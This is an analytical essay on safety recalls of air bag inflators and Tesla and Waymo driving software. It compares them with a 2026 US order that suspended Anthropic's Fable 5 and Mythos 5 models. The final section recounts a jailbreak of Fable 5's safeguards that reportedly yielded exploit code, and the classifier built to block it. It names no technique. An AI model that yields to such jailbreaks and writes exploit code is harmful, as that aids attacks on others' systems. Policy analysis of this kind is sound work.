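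Comparing ARC with other manufacturers could help set a limit on how many ruptures are acceptable. NHTSA had required all manufacturers to report suspected ruptures since 2015. It left out inflators made by Takata, the Japanese company behind the largest air bag recalls, because many were already under recall and seemed to fail in a different way. It found 18 potentially relevant reports about inflators from companies other than ARC and Takata. It then excluded ten ruptures abroad, six apparently substandard or imitation inflators, and one inflator with tool marks, which left one rupture to compare with ARC's seven.

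The exclusions are mostly reasonable, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. NHTSA did not estimate how many times the other companies' inflators had fired. The manufacturer in the one remaining case also agreed to broad recalls after the first rupture, so nobody knows how many more would have followed. Still, the case for a defect is stronger when other companies' versions of a part almost never rupture than when every company's version fails equally often, as seemed true of the X-car's brakes.

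### What 918 clean tests could exclude

Early in the investigation, manufacturers collected 918 of the inflators from salvage yards and fired them. None burst, and some commenters said this showed there was no defect.

If *n* randomly chosen inflators all fire safely, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so the tests can't rule out a failure rarer than that. If each inflator has a probability *p* of bursting, the chance that all *n* fire safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The same limit applies to tests of AI models.

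For 918 tests the bound is 3/918, or about one in 306. The tests were evidence against a rupture rate of 1%, but they could not rule out a rate of one in 192,829 deployments. At that rate, 918 tests would produce no ruptures more than 99% of the time. Excluding it would take about 578,000 tests without a rupture. Blomquist made a similar point in an expert report on Takata inflators, many types of which ruptured in fewer than 1% of cases. Even at that much higher rate, a small sample with no ruptures could not rule out a defect.

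The rule also holds only if the sample is typical. Most of the 918 inflators dated from 2001 to 2004 and came from Chrysler, Kia and GM vehicles, but the last four American ruptures were in cars from model years 2015 to 2017.

Carmakers' own safety records have the same weakness. According to Fortune (2024), some companies said that none of the millions of inflators in their vehicles had ruptured from the cause NHTSA identified. ABC News' *US stands by decision that 50 million air bag inflators are dangerous* reports that Fiat Chrysler had 4.9 million older vehicles with ARC inflators on the road and attributed its only rupture, in 2009, to a unique cause. Those were about a tenth of the vehicles in the case. If they also accounted for a tenth of the deployments, the average rate would predict 0.7 ruptures, with about a 50% chance of none. Fiat Chrysler's record therefore does not show that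 its inflators were safer than the rest, even if the 2009 rupture is left out.

NHTSA also used a similarly weak argument. By June 2018 ARC had installed automated borescope cameras on all its production lines to look for debris inside the center support. The agency knew of no ruptures in inflators that had passed this inspection, and it excluded them from the proposed recall. But these inflators were newer and presumably far fewer of them had deployed, so a clean record was likely whether or not the cameras helped.

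### One cause or several

ARC and the carmakers argued that the ruptures had no common cause. GM said X-rays of the inflator that killed Beaudoin showed nothing in the exit hole. It also suggested that excess or low-density propellant might have contributed to some ruptures. Kia called its rupture "an isolated case of unknown cause".

NHTSA's evidence from the road was incomplete. Excessive pressure had burst six of the seven inflators, and photographs of three of those showed material in the exit hole. ARC thought the material from the 2009 rupture was a piece of the pin used in welding, but nobody had tested it. In another case, the broken part had flown into the driver's headrest, and GM thought the material might be fabric. The seventh inflator, in a 2011 Chevrolet Malibu, had failed at a weld.

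The tests at ARC's factories were more informative. The company routinely fired sample inflators from each production lot and reported 34 ruptures to NHTSA. At least 23 shared features with the ruptures on the road. A group of manufacturers studied 14 of them, all passenger-side inflators, and found signs of a blocked exit in every one. In 2016 ARC produced four ruptures in 50 test deployments and identified five manufacturing variables that seemed to raise the risk when out of limits. It later tried to reproduce the failure more precisely but did not succeed.

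Debris alone is a poor predictor of failure. Seven of the 918 salvaged inflators had debris intruding on the exit hole, and all seven fired normally. ARC had rejected 195,166 inflators by March 2023 based on borescope inspections, which suggests that debris was common, though the agency did not say how many inflators were inspected. If hundreds of thousands of older inflators also contain debris, most would probably fire safely.

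NHTSA also cited a 2020 patent application in which ARC described some existing designs as "potentially hazardous for vehicle occupants" and proposed a new one with fewer simultaneous welds and a pressure relief. The application undercuts ARC's claim that it saw only isolated faults. It is weaker evidence that the old inflators were defective, since companies often improve products that are already acceptable.

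The wheels case had established that the law did not require NHTSA to find the root cause of a defect. NHTSA noted that BMW, GM and Volkswagen had each recalled some ARC inflators without identifying the cause, but those recalls were small. In a dispute over 51 million inflators, the cause mattered for deciding which ones to recall.

### How many inflators to recall

Manufacturers had first recalled only the production lot in which an inflator burst. After the seventh rupture, GM recalled whole models. NHTSA wanted to include every inflator that ARC and Delphi had welded in the same way before the borescopes:

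| Group | Size | Ruptures on U.S. roads |
|---|---|---|
| A single production lot | 36 to 2,687 vehicles in past recalls | None or one |
| GM's Buick Enclave, Chevrolet Traverse and GMC Acadia, 2014–2017 | Nearly 1 million vehicles | 3 |
| All inflators before the borescopes | About 51 million inflators | 7 |

The lot recalls were too narrow, because inflators outside the recalled lots kept bursting. ARC's description of the ruptures as random supports this, since if any inflator could contain the same kind of fault, recalling only those from the same lot as one that burst does little good.

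NHTSA may have grouped too many inflators together. All seven that ruptured were made with the same welding process, but so were all 51 million in the group, so the shared process proves little. Five of the seven came from ARC's plant in Reynosa, Mexico, and three were in Traverses that GM has since recalled, though those GM models made up about 2% of the vehicles. If every vehicle had faced the same risk, the chance of three or more ruptures in those models would have been well under one in a thousand. That figure overstates the evidence that they were riskier, because they stand out only in hindsight, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. Without the GM models, the rate for the rest falls to about one rupture in 330,000 deployments.

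NHTSA replied that it had found no evidence that any subgroup was safer, and that the manufacturers had to provide some. It quoted the steering-arm case on the "justice" of making manufacturers collect such data, but did not mention that the quotation comes from Judge Leventhal's partial dissent. The principle is still sensible when the manufacturers hold the production records.

In August 2024 NHTSA wrote that more analysis was unlikely to "shed meaningful light" on the open questions, but four months later it decided to investigate further. According to Carrier Management (2024), the agency told manufacturers it wanted more information on engineering differences between the inflators in their vehicles and on differences between factories, which it said could affect the appropriate scope of a recall. Sidley described the ARC matter as still pending when it wrote about the DTN order of April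 2026. Until NHTSA makes a final decision, most owners have no right to a notice or a free replacement.

When a manufacturer knows the cause of a defect, it can recall vehicles sooner and recall fewer of them. In November 2026 Honda recalled 810,592 vehicles with Takata inflators, although it knew of no ruptures in that group. Inquisitr's *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles* (2026) reports that Honda's monitoring had found signs of propellant breaking down in some regions. Long exposure to humidity and wide temperature swings can break down the propellant, so Honda could limit the recall to vehicles first sold or registered in 14 states and territories.

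The DTN inflators posed the same problem as ARC's, but they had a dozen known ruptures and no American carmakers defended them. All the ruptures known in April 2026 were in Chevrolet Malibus and Hyundai Sonatas, but NHTSA's order covered the inflators in any vehicle because the agency had no information that the danger was limited to those two models. An order limited to them would have missed a later death. In August, an inflator burst in a Chevrolet Equinox in Dallas and killed someone, the first known death in that model, according to Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026).

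## Tesla driver assistance: recalling software by remote update

Every car running the same version of software has the same fault, whereas only a few of ARC's 51 million inflators were ever likely to burst. When Tesla recalled its Autopilot driver-assistance system in December 2023, it estimated that all 2,031,220 recalled cars had the defect, and it planned to start repairing them over the internet almost at once. The recall came more than two years after NHTSA began investigating, and within another five months the agency doubted that the repair was good enough.

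### Software and the inattentive driver

NHTSA had stated in a September 2016 enforcement bulletin that it regards software, including updates installed after the sale, as motor vehicle equipment (NHTSA, 2016). A dangerous fault in software can therefore require a recall, just as a cracked wheel can. A manufacturer that fails to supply secure updates may also create a defect if the car becomes unsafe as a result.

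Citing the wheels case, NHTSA wrote that manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse of automated systems. One of its examples was a system that lets drivers hand over control but does not adequately allow for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take it back. Under this approach, a design can be defective even if the software works as its engineers intended and the driver ignored the manual.

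NHTSA also took the view that it can act on a software hazard once it knows the engineering cause, even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road. This is easier to apply to an ordinary programming error than to behavior a system has learned from examples, which engineers may be able to reproduce but not explain. The bulletin is guidance without the force of law, so a court could reject any of its positions.

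### Crashes at emergency scenes

Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Engineers class it as Level 2 automation, meaning the car steers, accelerates and brakes but the driver must supervise it constantly. In August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of eleven crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It sent questions to Tesla and twelve other manufacturers with Level 2 systems.

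By June 2022 the agency was studying 16 such crashes, which had injured 15 people and killed one. All happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla designed Autosteer for. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022).

Detailed data from eleven of the crashes suggested that they could not be explained solely by drivers ignoring Tesla's instructions to pay attention. Autopilot checked on drivers by sensing whether their hands were on the wheel and warning them if not. The cars had registered hands on the wheel in all eleven crashes, yet no driver had taken evasive action between two and five seconds before the impact. Nine of the cars had given no attention warning until the final minute before the crash, and four of those had given none at all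 since the driver last switched Autopilot on.

This was probably the best evidence in the case. Most of these drivers seem to have passed Tesla's check in the ordinary way and still failed to react, so the check was a poor measure of attention, regardless of how often Teslas crash or whether other cars crash less. The crashes would have been only weak evidence against the check if the drivers had tricked it. NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis and wrote that misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

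### What NHTSA counted

The investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which somebody had alleged that Autopilot was in use. They set aside 489. In 165 of those another vehicle was at fault, and in 131 there was too little information to judge. Another 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more ambitious system. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three types:

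| Type of crash | Crashes | Typical course of events |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with something ahead | 211 | An attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or soften it |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The car left the road on a wet or otherwise slippery surface |
| Autosteer switched off by accident | 111 | The driver moved the wheel enough to cancel the steering, but the cruise control stayed on |

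The first group included 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view for 109 of the collisions. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 and for less than two seconds in eight. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

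These figures don't show whether Autopilot made inattention more common, because people driving without any assistance also hit things they should have seen. To find out, NHTSA would have had to compare crash rates with and without Autopilot on similar roads, and it did not have the data. Tesla's cars generally reported a crash automatically only if it set off an air bag or a similar device, and air bags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that police record. The car also needed a working antenna and a phone signal to send the report.

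Most other manufacturers learned of crashes from their customers, so a simple count would have made Tesla look worse for collecting more data. Tesla's own published crash rates understate crashes, because they typically count only those that set off such a device. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of using misleading and incomplete statistics to promote FSD.

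### Comparing designs instead of crash rates

NHTSA had no usable rates, so it relied on the circumstances of the crashes and a comparison of designs. If a Tesla driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The rival systems NHTSA tested paused their steering and then resumed on their own. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot", since other companies mostly used more modest words such as "assist". It concluded that Tesla was an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving. The result was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

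Comparing designs is a reasonable substitute when crash counts are not comparable, but it requires more judgment than counting broken wheels and does not prove that drivers of rival cars pay more attention. The NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator, later examined two fatal crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es in partial automation hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. In court, Tesla could have demanded proof that Autopilot caused crashes that would not otherwise have happened, much as GM blamed drivers and roads for the X-car's skids. NHTSA would presumably have answered with the hands-on-wheel data and the rule on foreseeable misuse from the wheels case. Tesla agreed to a recall, so no judge had to rule on these arguments.

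### Two million cars, repaired remotely

Tesla and NHTSA met several times between October 16 and December 4, 2023. On December 5, Tesla decided on a recall, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as Autosteer controls that, in certain circumstances, "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla left the entry for the cause blank.

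The remedy was an update that made warnings more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and it suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla was installing the update in cars on the production line by December 7, five days before it filed the recall report. It planned to mail letters to owners on February 10, 2024. Many owners would therefore have received the update long before the letter.

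Tesla's remote update had reached 1,821,966 cars, or 90% of those recalled, by the first quarterly report of 2024, and 2,007,492, or 99%, by the end of 2025 (NHTSA, 2026). GM had needed more than four years to replace a third of the truck wheels it had offered to replace for free. But Tesla's figures only count cars that received the software. Its new warnings help only if drivers respond to them, whereas a new wheel removes the danger once it is fitted.

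Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, called the recall a compromise. He objected mainly that an update could not give older cars adequate equipment for monitoring the driver. Tesla acknowledged in its report that the additional controls would vary with each car's hardware. The update also did little about two of the original problems. Tesla did not promise that Autopilot would get better at stopping for a parked fire engine, and drivers could still use Autosteer on roads Tesla had not designed it for.

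### Did the update work?

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same three types in updated cars and concerns from the agency's early tests. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

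The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the update failed. In the year or so to August 2023, NHTSA had classified 216 reported crashes as one of the three types, about 17 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall would be fewer than five a month. The lower rate doesn't show that the update worked, because Tesla did not update every car at once and the 20 may not be a full count. A proper test would compare crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after the update, or measure directly whether drivers looked at the road more.

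A more serious weakness is that part of the remedy is optional. Drivers who find the checks annoying are the most likely to turn them off, and probably need them most.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns without including them in the recall. Such updates may well make the cars safer, but they make the recall harder to evaluate, because investigators have to work out which version each car was running when it crashed. GM caused similar confusion when it fitted a new ignition switch without changing the part number. NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion more than two and a half years after opening the query.

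NHTSA has sometimes accepted remote fixes without a recall. *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reports that, after Tesla issued six updates, the agency closed an inquiry into a feature that brings an unoccupied car to its owner. One update improved how the cars reacted to moving gates, and another added object detections from a separate neural network. NHTSA noted that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. Accepting updates this way is quicker than a formal recall, but it left Tesla with no duty to send owners a defect notice.

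### Full Self-Driving in glare and fog

FSD drives on city streets as well as highways. Despite its name, it is also a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA moved the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. By then it covered an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

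Glare, fog or dust can blind any camera, so NHTSA is examining whether FSD detects the problem and warns the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. In each crash with such visibility problems, FSD had either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

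Tesla began work on an improved warning system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. It later estimated that the new system might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla said that limits in its data and labeling kept it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla under-reported them.

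In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a much more detailed list of questions. A system like this typically calculates the probability that something is blocking the camera's view and warns the driver when that probability passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but causes more false alarms. NHTSA therefore asks for four counts in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026): correct warnings, missed problems, false alarms, and cases where the system correctly gave no warning. It also asks for the thresholds, the number of training examples showing fog, glare or dust, and ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers a warning.

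These questions suit learned behavior better than a count of crashes would. Nine crashes are too few to show whether a new version is safer, but tests on thousands of recorded scenes could reveal a difference, provided that Tesla did not also train the system on those scenes. NHTSA asked what Tesla had given up when it changed FSD to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility. Needless braking is also a safety problem, though apparently a milder one. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency closed that four-year-old inquiry in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

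Other NHTSA questions concerned the driver. The agency asked why Tesla had changed a poor-visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether they overstated what FSD could do. When someone asked Musk whether one version let drivers text, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". As with Chevrolet's camper brochure in the wheels case, a company that has encouraged misuse will have difficulty calling it unforeseeable.

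NHTSA also asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall for each relevant update and, if not, on what grounds. Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to answer, and an incomplete or late response could cost it up to $139 million.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns breaches of traffic law. It covered 2,882,566 cars and began with 58 reports, or about one for every 50,000 cars. Fourteen of the reports described crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody. In some incidents FSD drove through a red light, occasionally after coming to a complete stop. In others it turned or changed lanes into oncoming traffic.

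Even an attentive driver may be unable to correct FSD quickly enough. If a car waiting at a red light suddenly moves off, the driver has very little time to notice and brake. NHTSA is therefore asking whether drivers can supervise FSD at all when it moves unexpectedly, which is a different problem from the inattention it found with Autopilot.

Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) notes that the problem there may be repeatable, and that Tesla has since acted to fix it. NHTSA might have won the X-car case if it had been able to make one of those cars skid on demand. But correcting FSD's behavior at a known intersection does not show that the underlying weakness is gone. Investigators would learn more by testing the new version at other intersections with similar signals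 and lane markings, ideally ones Tesla did not know they would use.

The inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation in early 2026. Tesla asked for more time to answer some of NHTSA's questions, partly because its keyword search for traffic violations had returned thousands of irrelevant records. In January, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA extended the deadline to February 23 (NHTSA, 2026).

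### Crash reports with missing details

NHTSA learned of many of the crashes in these investigations through its Standing General Order of June 2021. The order requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, including fatal ones, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In the crashes at emergency scenes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average, so an order limited to systems still running at impact could have missed many of them.

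NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a car needed towing. The change reduces paperwork, but report counts from before and after it are not directly comparable, so a fall in reports after mid-2025 would not by itself mean that the systems had become safer.

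The public sees only part of what companies report. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed Phillip Eastman, an oncoming driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a redacted report in which Tesla listed its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further cases from the same redacted records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

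A driver assistance system can be on during a crash without having caused it. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that after a Tesla killed a woman in her home in June 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Redaction makes it harder for outsiders to distinguish crashes the system caused from crashes in which it was merely on, so it can hurt Tesla as well as protect it. Redaction also removes a check on the regulator. The Wisconsin trooper in the ignition switch case had relied partly on public complaints.

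### Cars without a driver

With driverless taxis, nobody can blame an inattentive driver, and investigators can often judge the car's behavior against traffic law. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition about roughly 1,000 Tesla Robotaxis that allegedly speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the petitioner's evidence was three videos. These are too few to establish how often the cars speed there, which Tesla's logs could presumably show.

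Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, recalled software over the way its cars behaved around school buses and finished installing the fix in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the fix, CBT News reported. Waymo controls its own fleet, so it did not have to persuade owners to accept the update or drivers to heed a warning. The new software apparently did not correct the behavior well enough.

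Carscoops reported in November 2026 that Waymo had issued two more safety recalls on the same day, one of them before it had a fix. The law allows this because the five-day reporting deadline applies whether or not the manufacturer knows how to repair the defect. Waymo can keep its taxis away from the conditions they handle badly until the new software is ready, whereas the owner of a private car would get a warning and have to decide whether to keep driving.

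## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The AI developer Anthropic controls its hosted models as directly as Waymo controls its taxis. On the evening of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers worldwide the same day. It objected to "recalling" a commercial model over what it considered a small flaw, but the shutdown was a withdrawal, because users lost the models altogether.

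### Three days on the market

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

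The US government and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concerns to the White House.

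The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Until further notice, the company needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it cut off all access to both models.

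### What an is-informed letter requires

Lutnick used export-control law, which restricts the transfer of technology with both civilian and military uses to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend these controls by publishing a rule, usually after inviting comments. It can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company needs a license for a particular export, effective immediately. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Lutnick's was unprecedented in its breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

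Lutnick relied partly on a regulation that lets BIS act when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter. Reuters reported that he warned of this risk, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right, because he stated the conclusion the regulation requires without the facts behind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

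BIS does not publish is-informed letters, and the public could read this one only because Bloomberg printed it on June 16. BIS also does not need other departments to approve the letters. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that BIS did not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licenses. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

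A company that wants to challenge such a letter in court has fewer legal grounds than a carmaker. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies, so the company has to make a more basic argument, such as that the department exceeded its powers.

Legion, an Anthropic customer that builds litigation software, made that argument when it sued the government in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It had a reasonable case. BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives had also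 passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

A person who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not the model's weights. The government could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by training another model on many of its answers. But the export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, as Harvard Law Review points out. Lutnick also relied on a rule about certain countries' spies, which was an odd basis for a ban that covered Canadians and Danes. The government lifted the ban a week after Legion sued, so a judge probably no longer needed to decide these questions.

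### The dispute over the danger

Officials told Anthropic that the problem was a jailbreak, while Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence. The two explanations are compatible, because if Fable's safeguards failed badly enough, a foreign intelligence service could get the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 from a publicly available product.

The order was still poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had a less restricted model and did not need a jailbreak.

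David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's side in public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts his claims that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak allowing the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's statements of June 12 and June 30 do not mention any such request. If officials did make one, the company had very little time to respond, since the think tank CEPA puts the gap between the corporate complaint and the shutdown at under 24 hours.

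Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It argued that shutting down every developer's models for this reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak. This objection is fair if any jailbreak is enough for a ban. But Lutnick did not say what standard he had in mind, and it may have been narrower, such as any jailbreak of a model with exceptional hacking ability.

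Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30 that was slightly less favorable to the company. It disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which may be what Sacks meant by a cyber weapon. Anthropic said every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

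Security experts outside the company largely agreed. On June 14, Stamos, Abdine, Aboukhadijeh and colleagues (2026) asked Lutnick to lift the ban in their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. They wrote that other models, including a Chinese open-weight one, could reproduce the results, and that the ban took the best tools away from defenders while rivals were catching up. SC Media reported that more than 100 people eventually signed. The signers' expertise gives the letter considerable weight, but they described the Amazon research as they understood it, and they can't all have seen it.

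The signatories also thought Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at hacking, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that the underlying model had unusual abilities that the jailbreak had not exposed, so its defense did not depend on the signatories' claim.

The evidence most awkward for the government comes from CAISI, the office that Kessler said was responsible for assessing such risks. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick had found inadequate. But they may have been judging the safeguards as a whole, which can be strong and still have a serious gap.

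### Suspicion at home and abroad

Many people doubted that the jailbreak was the real reason for the order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. This does not show that Lutnick acted in bad faith, but he could have answered the suspicion much better by publishing even a short account of the facts.

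The order also cut off friendly governments, some of which were using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "baffling" that the same administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". Christakis (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, but was not a deliberate move against Europe.

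Some supporters of AI regulation disliked the order as much as opponents of regulation did. One supporter, writing in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. R Street, a free-market think tank, noted that all software needs patching and asked whether the government could now shut down a model whenever someone reported a vulnerability.

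### How access returned

On June 26, Lutnick allowed the organizations on an attached list to use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign nationals employed by them or by Anthropic. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the department cared mainly about who was using it.

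Lutnick lifted the remaining controls in a June 30 letter, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which other organizations could have Mythos 5.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that filters requests. Anthropic says it stops the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a different one.

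Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

Anthropic described some of these commitments as extensions of work it was already doing. But when Lutnick eased the ban on June 26, he cited the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", so they may have been among the conditions for easing it. In a vehicle recall, by contrast, a carmaker that agrees to replace a defective wheel does not have to let NHTSA inspect next year's trucks before they go on sale.

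### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order that was supposed to make government testing voluntary. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

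The executive order states that nothing in its section on testing authorizes a mandatory licensing or permit requirement for new models. Some legal commentators thought the courts would quickly block any attempt to impose one without a statute, and Just Security published an analysis to that effect on June 9. Three days later, Lutnick relied on a statute Congress had passed in 2018. This did not breach the executive order, because the disclaimer covers only the testing section and another section preserves agencies' existing powers.

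OpenAI soon faced a similar restriction. On June 26 it announced its GPT-5.6 model but, at the government's request, limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

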